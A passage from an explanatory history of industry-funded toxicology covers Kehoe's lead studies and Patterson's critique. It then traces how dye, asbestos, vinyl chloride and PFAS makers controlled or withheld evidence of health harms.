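The Mexican study showed that people in a remote village could have lead in their bodies without exposure to leaded gasoline, so finding lead in an American didn't prove that it came from a car. But the villagers cooked in pots and ate from dishes that contained lead, which can get into food. Kehoe had therefore replaced a group exposed to lead at work with another exposed group. He had measured the lead in the dishes himself, and Needleman criticises him for dismissing it.

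Kehoe then ran balance studies to find out what the body does with lead. Volunteers took known amounts over long periods while his staff measured how much they excreted. He found that in most cases they eventually excreted as much as they took in. On this view, people could live with a steady intake of lead because their bodies would not keep accumulating it.

But a balance between intake and excretion doesn't show that the lead still in the body is harmless. If a person excretes one-thousandth of the lead in her body each day and absorbs 30 micrograms (millionths of a gram) a day, lead will build up until her body holds 30,000 micrograms, at which point she also excretes 30 a day. If she then starts absorbing 60 micrograms a day, the amount will rise to 60,000. In general, if she absorbs an amount *I* each day and excretes a fraction *k* of what her body holds, the amount settles at *I*/*k*.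 She is in balance both times, with twice as much lead in her body the second time, and the balance doesn't show whether either amount makes her ill. Real bodies are more complicated, since bone can store lead for decades, but the point still holds.

Kehoe answered that question with a threshold. In 1966 he said that doctors had not found lead poisoning in infants and very young children with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or about 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre). He also had volunteers breathe lead in a closed chamber, and estimated from the results that air with up to about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre was safe.

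Kehoe's blood threshold depended on what doctors called lead poisoning. In the 1950s and 1960s, Bridbord and Hanson explain, doctors usually meant obvious illness, such as anaemia, stomach pain, or damage to the nerves, kidneys or brain. They associated these conditions with blood levels of 60 to 80 micrograms per decilitre or more, a range that starts below Kehoe's threshold. A doctor who diagnoses poisoning only when a child is visibly ill will miss less obvious damage at lower levels, such as slower learning. Kehoe had estimated a level below which doctors did not see severe poisoning. Calling that level safe required assuming that lead did nothing important before symptoms appeared.

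Kehoe had once been less confident in private. In the 1947 memorandum he told Ethyl that a healthy adult could safely take in about half a milligram of soluble lead a day with food, over many years. The average American was already taking in 0.3 milligrams a day with food and drink, and some people were breathing in about another 0.1 milligrams. These figures can't simply be added, since the body absorbs lead differently from the lungs and the gut, but they left little room below Kehoe's limit. He warned of "the narrowness of the present margin of safety" for the public.

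He proposed to study inhaled lead with the same care, but slowly. Spreading the work over several years would keep the annual cost down, he wrote, and the work would "not assume the character of urgency". He also told the executives that a large, long-running project would help keep the laboratory financially stable. By the early 1950s TEL manufacturers were using more than 100,000 tons of lead a year, so drivers were releasing a great deal of lead into the air while the research continued.

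### What a contaminated comparison group hides

Patterson estimated the size of the error in Kehoe's comparisons. He argued that scientists were confusing two meanings of "normal". A typical level of lead is the one most people have, while a natural level is the one they would have if nobody had mined lead and spread it around. In 1965 he estimated that the average American's blood contained at least 100 times the natural level of lead.

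Suppose a researcher wants to know how much pollution adds to the lead in city residents. Patterson told the Senate in 1966 that people in American cities had about 0.17 parts of lead per million in their blood, compared with 0.11 for people outside cities. These figures are equal to 17 and 11 micrograms per 100 grams. If the natural level is a hundredth of the city figure, it is about 0.17 micrograms. The researcher's answer depends on which group she compares the city residents with:

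| Comparison group | Lead in its blood (micrograms per 100 g) | Extra lead in city residents | Share of city residents' lead that she attributes to pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other residents of the same city | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| People outside cities | 11 | 6 | 35% |
| People with only natural lead (Patterson's estimate) | 0.17 | 16.8 | 99% |

She uses people outside cities as her baseline and finds that city residents have about one and a half times the normal amount of lead. Her lab work and arithmetic are correct, but pollution has added 10.8 micrograms to people outside cities and 16.8 to city residents, so her comparison misses nearly two-thirds of the lead city residents absorbed from pollution. If she compares city residents with their neighbours, as Kehoe compared workers at the same plant, she may find no difference. A bigger sample would make her estimate more precise but wouldn't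 correct the baseline.

Kehoe and most other researchers also worked with chemicals, instruments and air that contained traces of lead, which could contaminate their samples. If this added 10 micrograms to every sample, a city resident with 17 would appear to have 27, and a person with only natural lead would appear to have just over 10. The difference would be correct, but the city resident would seem to have less than three times the natural amount instead of 100 times. A chemist who never saw a reading near zero could easily conclude that no human being was free of lead.

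Patterson estimated the hundredfold figure from geochemistry, comparing how much lead moves through the environment naturally with how much industry adds. He had no blood from people who lived before lead mining. But even if his estimate was ten times too high, a city resident would have had ten times the natural level, and Kehoe's comparison groups would still have hidden most of the increase.

### Patterson's paper and Kehoe's review

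Patterson came to the subject by accident, while using the isotopes of lead (atoms of lead with different masses) to study the age of the Earth at the California Institute of Technology. Stray lead could ruin his measurements, and he kept finding more of it in his chemicals, in soil and in ice than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and made his staff wear gowns and masks. Once he could trust his measurements, he realised that the stray lead was worth studying too, because it was pollution.

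In 1965 Kathryn Boucot, who edited the *Archives of Environmental Health*, invited Patterson to write an editorial about lead pollution. He sent her a long article, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. She chose Kehoe as one of its reviewers.

Kehoe reviewed the article and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could see its faults. He told Boucot that Patterson's inferences about natural lead were "remarkably naive" and that Patterson was "woefully ignorant" of biology. Kehoe was annoyed that someone from another field had dismissed more than thirty years of careful work, but he agreed that the issue could not be "swept under the rug".

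In his letter, which Needleman quotes at length, Kehoe also conceded that people had changed the face of the Earth and, in doing so, the chemical composition of their own bodies. He thought Patterson's mistake was to overlook that this had happened with many minerals. For Kehoe, the important question was whether the body could adapt, and it appeared to him that it could adapt to lead.

This argument differed from the claim that lead was natural. If people had raised the amount of lead in their bodies, finding lead in everyone could not show that it was harmless. Kehoe now needed evidence that the body could cope with the extra lead. Patterson answered that a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for humans to have evolved a defence. That was a good reply to a claim about evolution, but Kehoe was also claiming that the existing human body could adjust to more lead. The balance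 studies showed that people could excrete more lead when they took in more, but they did not show that the lead people retained did no damage.

Kehoe and Patterson also disagreed about what poisoning is. Kehoe treated it as a condition a person either had or didn't have. Patterson thought the body responded to lead by degrees, and that classical poisoning was the extreme end. He thought lead levels below the accepted threshold might have effects that doctors could not detect or would blame on something else.

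They disagreed about air in a similar way. City air contained a little over one microgram of lead per cubic metre, about a hundredth of what Kehoe considered safe. Patterson estimated the natural level at 0.0005 micrograms, which meant city air had about 2,000 times the natural amount. They could agree on the measurement and still draw opposite conclusions, because Kehoe compared it with the amount that made people ill, while Patterson compared it with the amount that would have been there without industry.

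Patterson had weaker evidence of harm than of exposure. He believed that lead was making large numbers of people ill, but in the mid-1960s researchers had not firmly established that ordinary levels did so. Many doctors were more worried about lead paint, which was poisoning children in run-down housing. Kehoe had insisted since 1925 that critics prove actual harm before a company withdrew its product, and Patterson had not yet done that. But he had undermined the main reason for thinking that ordinary levels were safe.

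### The Senate hearings of June 1966

Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine chaired a subcommittee on air and water pollution that heard testimony from both men. Surgeon General William Stewart, who spoke earlier than Kehoe, told the senators that lower exposures might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women, and that some studies had found an association between lead and mental retardation.

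Kehoe told the senators that nobody had investigated any other air pollution problem as intensively as lead, or with "such definitive results". He said that lead was inevitably present in the Earth's surface, plants and animals, and that people had never been able to avoid absorbing it. This was true, but it didn't answer Patterson's complaint, which was about how much lead people absorbed.

Muskie asked whether the growth of traffic had put more lead into the air. Kehoe replied that the amount in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War because the city had been able to get better coal. This explanation weakens his point, since a large enough fall in lead from coal could have hidden a rise in the lead people took in from exhaust. Needleman thinks even the overall fall may not have been real, because the early surveys took more of their samples at industrial sites. Kehoe insisted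 that there was "not the slightest evidence" that traffic policemen, service station attendants or ordinary drivers were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937.

When Muskie asked whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of poisoning, Kehoe said few people would be as certain as he was. Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain, and Kehoe answered that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

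That was probably true, and it was part of the problem. In the same testimony, Kehoe said openly that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the companies that made and distributed the additives. He offered this as a reason to trust his conclusions, but it also meant that a senator who wanted a second opinion had few people to ask.

Patterson testified a week later. He said that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead through the environment each year, while industry released millions. He argued that lead in the air caused the higher blood lead levels in cities. He also noted that the National Air Sampling Network, which did not belong to Kehoe's organisation, had recorded a rise in lead in Cincinnati's air.

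Patterson was especially angry with the Public Health Service, which had worked with the lead industry on a survey of three cities. The report did not distinguish natural levels of lead from typical ones. Muskie asked whether it was logical to make that distinction. "Not if your purpose is to sell lead," Patterson replied. He argued that a health agency violated its duty when it worked with an industry to decide whether that industry's product was endangering the public.

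By his own account, Patterson lost funding after his paper appeared. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he recalled that a group from Ethyl had visited him and tried to "buy me out" by offering to support research that would help their cause. He responded with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day show that Ethyl was poisoning people. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and neither did the American Petroleum Institute. He wrote that some of his university's trustees also tried to get him fired.

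One of the people involved gave this account 27 years after the paper. The order of events doesn't prove that Ethyl caused the losses, since agencies and trade bodies end contracts for many reasons. The oil companies at least had an obvious motive, because they sold leaded gasoline. But until then their trade body had paid a substantial sum to the scientist who became the fuel's most effective critic, so industry funding evidently hadn't kept him quiet.

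### What the money explains

Kehoe could easily have made some of his errors without Ethyl's influence. Most scientists of his time used "normal" to mean average, and assumed that an average amount of lead was harmless. Few could measure traces of lead without contaminating their samples. Doctors looked for severe poisoning because that was what brought patients to them. Even the publicly funded committee of 1926 used a comparison group that breathed the same city's air as the exposed group.

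Money was only one reason for the anger at Patterson's paper. Many toxicologists also resented a geochemist telling them about the human body. Herbert Stokinger, a former head of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a friend of Kehoe's, complained to the journal about the paper. Nriagu presents the letter as a lament, but Stokinger also wrote that the paper would start a "large and necessary program of investigation".

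Industry funding better explains why the errors lasted so long. Kehoe wrote in 1947 that the "recognized needs and interests of the industries served" largely determined his laboratory's work. Ethyl needed to know how to keep its workers healthy and how much lead people could tolerate, and Kehoe studied both in detail. The company had much less reason to pay for research into whether ordinary lead levels slowed children's learning, or for a rival laboratory to repeat his measurements with cleaner equipment. A second well-funded group might have made the same mistakes, but it would have had a strong reason to check Kehoe's work for errors.

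The assumptions of the time also can't explain the contrast between Kehoe's private warning about a narrow margin of safety and his public certainty in 1966. He may have honestly changed his mind after nearly twenty more years of research, including the chamber experiments on inhaled lead. But he had run those experiments himself, in a laboratory Ethyl had helped build, while he was responsible for the company's medical affairs. The senators had no comparable study by anyone else to compare with his.

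## Company control of research on dyes, asbestos and vinyl chloride, 1930s to 1970s

Kehoe's conclusions suited the companies that paid him, so they had little reason to stop him from publishing. But between the 1930s and the 1970s, the dye, asbestos and vinyl chloride industries each paid for animal experiments that pointed to cancer, and the companies then had to decide whom to tell.

### Dyes: Hueper at the Haskell Laboratory

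Doctors had suspected since 1895 that making synthetic dyes could cause bladder cancer. That year the German surgeon Ludwig Rehn reported three cases among 45 men who made a dye called fuchsine. By 1906 he had found 38 cases (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, *Workers Died of Dyes*, 2021). DuPont began making dyes around the end of the First World War at Deepwater, New Jersey, where it later made TEL.

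Wilhelm Hueper, a German-trained pathologist in Philadelphia, wrote to DuPont's president in 1932 to warn him that the company's dye workers would get bladder cancer, as other dye workers had. By Hueper's account, he heard several months later that DuPont had found no cases. About four months later, its medical director, George Gehrmann, came to tell him it now had 26. Hueper told him to expect more, because he had worked out that the disease took about 15 years to appear and DuPont had hired its first dye workers in 1917. Later surveys found an average delay of 16 years for the most potent of the dye chemicals, according to Badger's *Miscellaneous Chemical Carcinogens*.

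This story comes from an interview Hueper gave long afterwards, but Gehrmann's figures are consistent with it. Gehrmann told a medical symposium in 1933 that he had found 25 cases among 532 workers, and he published the figures the next year. He suspected three chemicals, including beta-naphthylamine. A company official later disputed Hueper's claim that DuPont had published nothing on the hazard, and Gehrmann's paper supports the official.

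DuPont hired Hueper in 1934 to work at its new Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology, which later studied the company's PFAS. He tested beta-naphthylamine, a chemical used to make dyes, on dogs because he thought they processed such chemicals much as people do. Other researchers had given similar chemicals to rabbits and mice without producing bladder tumours. Hueper gave beta-naphthylamine to 16 dogs for two to three years, by injection and by mouth, and kept four others for comparison. Thirteen of the 16 developed bladder tumours.

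His choice of animal made a great difference. Georgiana Bonser, a British pathologist, got the same result in dogs in 1943. In *The Carcinogenic Activity of 2-Naphthylamine* (1956), Bonser, Clayson and colleagues reported that of five rabbits that survived four years of treatment, one had a small benign growth in the bladder and another had an abnormally thick bladder lining. A company that wanted a reassuring result could have got one by testing rabbits, without falsifying anything.

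Hueper also asked to see the dye plant, where he found chemicals spread about carelessly. When he reported this to DuPont's executives, they restricted his access to the plant. Nabavizadeh and colleagues write that the company also obstructed publication of the dog experiments. DuPont dismissed him in late 1937, but the full report came out in 1938, after a short delay. Their account doesn't explain how DuPont obstructed him or how he overcame it, so it's hard to tell whether the company had a formal veto.

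Publication did little for the workers, because DuPont went on making and using beta-naphthylamine until 1955, 17 years after the report. In 1976 the company said that 339 of the roughly 2,000 workers exposed to the chemical since 1919, about one in six, had developed bladder cancer. That figure is an undercount, because DuPont did not track the men who had left the company.

In 1947 one of DuPont's medical directors warned his counterpart at Calco, another dye maker, about the danger. *Doubt Is Their Product* (2021), a blog post about David Michaels's book of that name, says this letter later ended a group of lawsuits by workers with bladder cancer. Their lawyer told them that DuPont had met its duty by warning its customers. The law also barred them from suing their own employer, so they had to settle for workers' compensation. If this second-hand account is right, the letter protected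 DuPont from the lawsuits, though the warning did not reach the men who handled the chemical.

### Asbestos: results that belonged to the sponsors

Asbestos manufacturers had firmer control over research at the Saranac Laboratory in Saranac Lake, New York, though they did not run it. Its director, Leroy Gardner, was the leading American authority on animal experiments with harmful dusts. By the mid-1930s doctors knew that asbestos caused asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and a few had published cases of lung cancer in people with the disease.

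The most detailed description of the contract comes from a partisan source, *The Saranac Coverup*, an episode of the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, from a law firm that represents asbestos victims. It describes a 1936 agreement between the laboratory and nine companies. The companies would own the results, which would be published only "if deemed desirable". A letter between two of the sponsors supports the claim about ownership. In *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), Keasbey & Mattison Company, a smaller manufacturer, told Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, that a Saranac report was "the property of those who advanced the funds".

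Gardner had 11 mice breathe the dust of chrysotile, the most widely used kind of asbestos, and judged that nine of them had developed tumours. He reported this to Johns-Manville in 1943. According to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995), the companies then refused to take the cancer research any further. Gerrit Schepers, who became the laboratory's director in the 1950s, also printed Gardner's handwritten notes on each mouse.

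Gardner calculated that the tumour rate was six times what he usually saw in this kind of mouse, so he would normally have expected one or two cases in 11. Although 11 mice is a very small sample, the chance of seeing nine or more cases if the dust had no effect would have been less than one in a million.

The experiment's weak point was that Gardner had no comparison group of similar mice breathing clean air at the same time. The mice he remembered from other experiments may have died too young to develop tumours, or he may have examined them less closely. The tumours he recorded ranged from three small adenomas, which are benign, to a large adenocarcinoma, a malignant tumour, that had spread to the liver and spleen. He put question marks beside two others.

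Philip Enterline, an epidemiologist, argued in 1993 that Gardner had found only the benign tumours that such mice develop anyway. He took Gardner's application to the National Cancer Institute for a better study as a sign that Gardner doubted the result. Schepers replied that scientists often follow up findings they believe, and said that most of the tumours were malignant. The notes fall between the two accounts, showing one clear cancer and several possible ones. The slides have disappeared, so nobody can re-examine them to settle the dispute.

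Gardner died in 1946, leaving a long manuscript on asbestos. The sponsors reviewed a version of it in 1948. Keasbey & Mattison wanted to delete the whole paragraph on tumours, headed "Neoplasm", because the experiments were "inconclusive". The companies also numbered the copies and asked for them back, according to *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, and two colleagues published a shortened version in 1951. Schepers found that it repeated many of Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but did not mention the mouse tumours.

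The companies had a reasonable case for leaving the tumours out. The experiment had no proper controls, and even in the law firm's podcast account, Gardner himself had recommended omitting the cancer data until he could run a controlled study. Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had published one of the early cancer cases, disagreed and recommended printing the manuscript as Gardner had left it. Either course could have been honest, but the case for waiting depended on somebody running the controlled study and publishing it.

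Vorwald started that study in 1951 with money from the Quebec asbestos mining companies, using a strain of mouse that seldom developed cancer. After 14 months, 9.5% of the 179 mice breathing chrysotile had tumours (about 17 mice), compared with 5.5% of the 181 in clean air (about 10), a difference that could easily be chance. By the time all the mice had died, Schepers reports, the tumour rate was 5.7 times as high in the exposed group as in the controls, close to Gardner's original estimate. Vorwald took the slides with him when he left Saranac, so Schepers could not check the types of tumour. Schepers urged Vorwald to publish the study, but he never did.

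In 1949, as a visiting researcher for the South African government, Schepers had learned how sensitive the subject was. At Saranac he found Gardner's mouse slides and a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers with cancer. The mining companies' lawyer had carried the cases to Gardner by hand. Two company doctors in Quebec were astonished when Schepers mentioned the cases to them. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers, because the lawyer was collecting the cases of retired men and the companies had kept these from their own medical staff.

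The mouse slides were gone when Schepers returned to Saranac. Johns-Manville's chief lawyer asked him to withdraw his report to South Africa, then flew there to try to retrieve it. Schepers stopped discussing the findings in the United States, and later, as director, he sent reports on asbestos and cancer to the sponsors. He described these events more than 40 years later, partly to defend Gardner's reputation, so some of the motives he attributes to others are guesses.

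Much of the laboratory's evidence stayed private until some three decades after Gardner's report, when lawyers for victims suing the companies obtained the files. *The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) concluded that the industry had systematically developed and then suppressed evidence that asbestos causes cancer. That seems right about Saranac, but the companies could not suppress all the evidence. In 1947 Britain's chief factory inspector reported cancer of the lung or its lining in 13.2% of people with asbestosis, ten times the rate in people with silicosis, another dust disease. The Saranac findings would have mattered most for chrysotile, which the company doctors in Quebec still believed did not cause cancer.

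### Vinyl chloride: a promise between companies

Manufacturers make PVC, one of the most common plastics, from vinyl chloride gas. For decades the air in American plants could contain up to 500 parts per million (ppm) of the gas. In 1959 V.K. Rowe, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, told another producer, B.F. Goodrich, that he expected this level to cause "rather appreciable injury" over time. He asked Goodrich to keep this confidential, as Sass, Castleman and Wallinga recount in *Vinyl Chloride* (2005). Dow published its animal data two years later and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. It also adopted that limit in its own plants, according to a company statement in C&EN's *Cancer Deaths Among PVC Workers Cause Concern*.

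The other producers resisted. *Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, describes a 1966 meeting at which 50 companies objected to a proposed limit of 50 ppm. The committee that set recommended limits then postponed the change. Its chairman was Herbert Stokinger, who had recently complained about Patterson's paper on lead.

By then, some workers who cleaned PVC tanks had developed acroosteolysis, a painful disease that dissolves bone in the fingers. Goodrich asked Kehoe to investigate and told a doctor at another of its plants to look for cases "as quietly as possible". The Manufacturing Chemists Association, the producers' trade body, then paid the University of Michigan for a study. The researchers recommended keeping vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. The association's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report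 as written. It accepted a version saying that the cause was unknown and that 50 ppm was a sign of adequate ventilation.

The evidence of cancer came from Luigi Viola, a researcher in Rome who was trying to reproduce the bone disease in rats. He had them breathe vinyl chloride at 30,000 ppm and found tumours instead. His results came out in 1971. In an undated press release, the Manufacturing Chemists Association said that American producers had known of no link to cancer before May 1970. Viola's doses were 60 times the American legal limit for workers, so European producers paid Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher near Bologna, to test lower ones. By late 1972 Maltoni had found liver and kidney cancers in animals breathing 250 ppm, half the legal limit.

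American companies learned of Maltoni's results only after agreeing to keep them confidential. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group* (1972) confirmed an agreement with the Europeans to share data on "vinyl chloride carcinogenesis". At the meeting in Washington on 14 November, a representative of the British company ICI would not discuss the European research until everyone had cleared their notepaper from the tables. Such an agreement can have an ordinary purpose, since companies may refuse to share unfinished research that a partner might release early. But it also meant that an American producer could not warn its own workers about the results without breaking its promise.

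The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace hazards, publicly requested information on vinyl chloride on 30 January 1973. That month the American producers agreed not to mention the European research or "the question of carcinogenesis" when they announced their own animal study, according to minutes quoted by the campaign group EWG. A confidential Dow memo from March, which PBS published with other industry documents, said that the companies needed data "to refute, or to explain the European data". Its author also wanted the government to help design the tests, because this would commit it to the results.

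### What NIOSH heard in July 1973

At a meeting on 17 July 1973, David Duffield of ICI told NIOSH that the European experiments on rats had "produced some tumors". Asked about doses, he said that tumours had appeared at levels as low as 250 ppm and that the comparison groups had none. His statements are in the trade body's own notes of the meeting, which Best (1973) circulated under the subject *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*. Sass and colleagues are therefore not quite right that industry representatives avoided any mention of Maltoni's findings when they met government officials that summer.

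However, the notes contain nothing about liver cancer. Duffield described the study as unfinished and said that a thorough examination of ICI's employees had shown no sign of danger. The company representatives also pointed out weaknesses in Viola's work. The NIOSH officials asked about the strain of rats and how the chemical might act in the body, but there is no sign that they asked which organs had tumours. NIOSH's director, Marcus Key, called the meeting highly useful.

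Best wrote these notes for the companies, so he may have made their presentation sound more candid than it was. But *NIOSH Testimony by M. M. Key, August 21, 1974* supports the notes on the main point. Key told the Senate that his agency had known about the European studies, but not that they had found liver cancers.

The omission mattered because the type of tumor would have told officials what to look for. Workers die of many kinds of cancer, so "some tumors" in rats would not help a doctor recognise which deaths the gas might have caused. Maltoni's animals had developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels there that is so rare that even a few cases at one factory stand out. On 22 January 1974, NIOSH learned that former workers at Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of the same cancer, with four cases in about five years.

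American producers had known about the liver cancers for about 14 months before the deaths became public. They could say that the experiments were unfinished, that Maltoni's results were due for publication in late 1974, and that the Europeans had already informed the British government. Scientists normally wait for complete results, but workers were breathing vinyl chloride in the meantime.

The companies began protecting themselves before the results were complete. In March 1973 Allied Chemical considered ending sales of vinyl chloride as a spray-can propellant because the market was small and the potential liability large. At the July meeting, Dow and Ethyl representatives said their companies had already stopped. The Food and Drug Administration still had to recall hair sprays containing the gas in April 1974.

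After the deaths became public, the government quickly cut the legal limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm, effective in April 1975. Industry spokesmen predicted plant closures and lost jobs, but nearly every American plant met the new limit within two years while sales kept growing. Price (2005) replied for the chemical industry's trade body, in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, that Sass and colleagues had misrepresented the evidence. Her objections mainly concerned later studies of other cancers and the EPA's review of them, not what the companies said in 1973.

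### How these cases compare with lead

The delay depended on who held the results and who could get them out.

| Product | Who controlled the results | Time before outsiders learned of them | What brought them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-naphthylamine | DuPont, as Hueper's employer | About a year or less after his dismissal | Publication in a journal |
| Asbestos | The companies that paid Saranac | About three decades | Lawsuits |
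| Vinyl chloride | European and American producers jointly | About 14 months after the Americans were told | Deaths at Goodrich |

The makers of dyes, asbestos and vinyl chloride controlled research on their products, as the lead industry did, but in a different way. Kehoe published his lead research freely, but his comparison groups hid much of the problem. Hueper, Gardner and Maltoni used experiments that could detect the danger, so the companies exercised control by deciding who saw the results. Industry also paid for much of the best evidence against these products, which nobody else was funding at the time.

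Publishing evidence of a hazard quickly didn't always lead to prompt protection for workers. Beta-naphthylamine stayed in use for 17 years after Hueper's 1938 report, while the new vinyl chloride limit took effect about 15 months after NIOSH learned of the deaths. By 1974 a federal agency had the power to set limits, and no such agency had existed when Hueper published. The Louisville deaths were also much harder to dismiss than tumours in dogs.

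These three cases can't show how companies usually behaved, because a company that published bad results within a couple of years, as Dow did in 1961, would have left much less for historians to uncover.

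## PFAS: what 3M and DuPont found and when they disclosed it, 1961 to 2006

PFOA and PFOS are the two best-known PFAS. Each has a chain of eight carbon atoms with fluorine attached, which is why DuPont's staff called PFOA "C8". The carbon-fluorine bond is so strong that the chain resists heat, water and oil, as well as the natural processes that break down most other chemicals. This resistance made PFAS useful in coatings, but it also means they stay in soil, water and people for a very long time.

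3M acquired a process for making PFAS in 1948 and began selling one of them, PFOA, to DuPont a few years later. DuPont used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. 3M put PFOS, or chemicals that turn into it, in Scotchgard stain repellent, Scotchban food packaging and firefighting foam. It made at least 100 million pounds of PFOS and those related chemicals between 1951 and 2000, according to ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024).

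People excrete PFOA very slowly. In a memorandum on its case against DuPont, later posted online, the EPA (2013) estimated that the human body takes about 4.37 years to get rid of half of it. Someone who stopped absorbing PFOA would still have about a fifth of it ten years later. Someone who kept absorbing the same small amount would eventually accumulate about six years' worth. Male rats get rid of half in seven to nine days, so feeding PFOA to rats for a few weeks can't show what decades of exposure do to a person.

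### DuPont's rats and its workers' livers

DuPont's Haskell Laboratory, where Hueper had studied dye chemicals in the 1930s, also tested the chemicals used to make Teflon. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) is the source of much of what outsiders know about the results. In 1961 Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, reported that several of these chemicals enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. She wanted staff to handle them "with extreme care" and keep them off their skin. The chemicals were C6, C9 and a material called ART. They had the same use as PFOA, but PFOA was not among them. Hood's report treated an enlarged liver as the most sensitive sign of poisoning, though an enlarged liver is not always diseased.

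By 1970 DuPont's Haskell laboratory had also found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested", according to W.E. Hilton, who worked at Washington Works. Gaber and colleagues don't say which species was tested or at what dose. In a series of tests in 1979, which they describe in more detail, a PFOA salt enlarged rats' livers at low doses and left some rats with ulcerated corneas. Two dogs that swallowed a single dose of 450 milligrams died two days later.

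Doctors outside the company had published reports of a flu-like illness in workers who smoked cigarettes contaminated with Teflon, and a 1973 study found that an overheated Teflon pan could kill quail and parakeets. But these reports were about fumes from the finished plastic. Outsiders could read very little about the chemical that was getting into workers' blood and, later, their neighbours' water.

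DuPont also had some evidence from its workers. In 1978 its occupational physician, Y.L. Power, reviewed the records of 31 employees who had worked with C8 and was disturbed to find borderline high liver tests in about 60% of them. He didn't consider the results medically significant and thought the group was too small to prove anything. But he also reported that high liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among people working near Teflon as among employees elsewhere.

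The company then had two laboratories test the samples. Their measurements rose and fell together, but they used different normal ranges, so the same reading could be abnormal at one laboratory and normal at the other. DuPont used the more lenient range and concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem. It could have avoided choosing a range by comparing the exposed workers' readings directly with everyone else's.

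### 3M's blood tests and monkeys

Academic scientists were the first to notice a compound like PFOS in ordinary people's blood. Donald Taves had found an unfamiliar fluorine compound in his own blood, and in August 1975 his colleague Warren Guy phoned 3M to ask whether Teflon or Scotchgard might be the source. "We plead ignorance," a 3M chemist wrote in his notes of the call, according to the nonprofit newsroom Type Investigations. Within months, 3M's scientists found that the compound matched PFOS.

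Taves and Guy published their finding that people had a mysterious fluorine compound in their blood. 3M withheld the fact that the compound was its own product. Taves recalled that company representatives came to his laboratory wanting to know everything about his work, but told him nothing in return. Guy had no funding to pursue the question and became a dentist.

In 1976 3M found that workers at its plant in Cottage Grove, Minnesota, had about 1,000 times the normal level of fluorine compounds in their blood. The company's medical director published a study in 1980 that reported high levels in workers and no ill effects. By then 3M had also detected traces in blood from Red Cross donors, but it did not announce that finding for another two decades.

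The company also fed PFOS to rats every day in the late 1970s. At about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the second-lowest dose, half the rats died and there were signs of liver damage. At higher doses they all died. 3M then tested monkeys, which turned out to be more sensitive:

- In one 1978 study, the researchers set the dose of PFOS too high by mistake and every monkey died within days.
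- Another experiment showed that 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram a day could kill a monkey within weeks.
- Monkeys given PFOA developed tiny lesions in the spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow, all of which are important to the immune system.

For a person weighing 70 kilograms, 4.5 milligrams per kilogram would be about 315 milligrams, roughly the amount of aspirin in a standard tablet and far more PFOS than anyone was absorbing from food packaging. The monkeys' deaths showed that PFOS was a potent poison, but not that ordinary exposure was dangerous. 3M already knew by then that PFOS was accumulating in people.

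By 1978, section 8(e) of TSCA required 3M to report evidence of substantial risk to the EPA within 15 days. That spring, a company committee considered whether the animal studies or the build-up in workers' blood met that standard, and decided that the evidence wasn't strong enough (Spencer 2021). Type Investigations quotes 1978 minutes in which eight employees agreed that both chemicals "should be regarded as toxic". They also noted that PFOA had changed rats' livers at lower levels than 3M had measured in one of its workers, which suggested "a possible human health problem", but they concluded that this was not a substantial risk.

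The committee could perhaps have defended this in the spring, since the law did not require companies to report every sign of toxicity and many useful chemicals poison rats at high doses. It became harder to defend after the monkey results came in later that year. In 1979 an internal review called PFOS "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended starting lifetime tests on rodents as soon as possible. Type Investigations found no sign that 3M ran them.

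That June, 3M's executives flew to San Francisco to consult Harold Hodge, a respected toxicologist. They told him about the dead animals and the workers' abnormal livers, but not everything they knew. Hodge advised them to find out whether PFOS was in people, at what levels, and for how long. If the levels were high and widespread and the chemical stayed in the body, he said, "we could have a serious problem". He phoned a week later to ask them to note in the minutes how important this was. ProPublica reports that the official notes left out his warning.

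A 3M committee also gave research on the immune system high priority in 1983, but little came of it. In 1992 Frank Gilliland, a physician who had studied 115 of the company's male workers, found that those with more fluorine in their blood had different levels of some immune cells. He published a finding about prostate cancer, but his paper on immunity never came out. In 2000 Philippe Grandjean, who later showed that PFAS weaken children's response to vaccines, considered studying their effect on immunity. He decided against it because scientists in his field believed the chemicals were inert.

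### Babies and tap water

In 1980 DuPont and 3M sent out a questionnaire about workers' pregnancies. DuPont looked at eight pregnancies. One baby had eye defects and a single nostril, another had defects of the eye and tear duct, and a third had PFAS in its cord blood. The eye defects were especially worrying because 3M had seen eye changes in unborn rats whose mothers had received C8.

Eight pregnancies are too few to show what caused the defects. If about 3% of babies have a serious birth defect, two or more cases among eight would happen by chance about 2% of the time. That was a good reason to study more pregnancies. DuPont later funded a study of PFOA's effects, by the C8 Science Panel, under a legal settlement. The diseases that Gaber and colleagues list from that study include kidney and testicular cancer but no birth defects. The cord blood was stronger evidence on a narrower question,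 since it showed that PFOA could pass from a mother to her unborn child.

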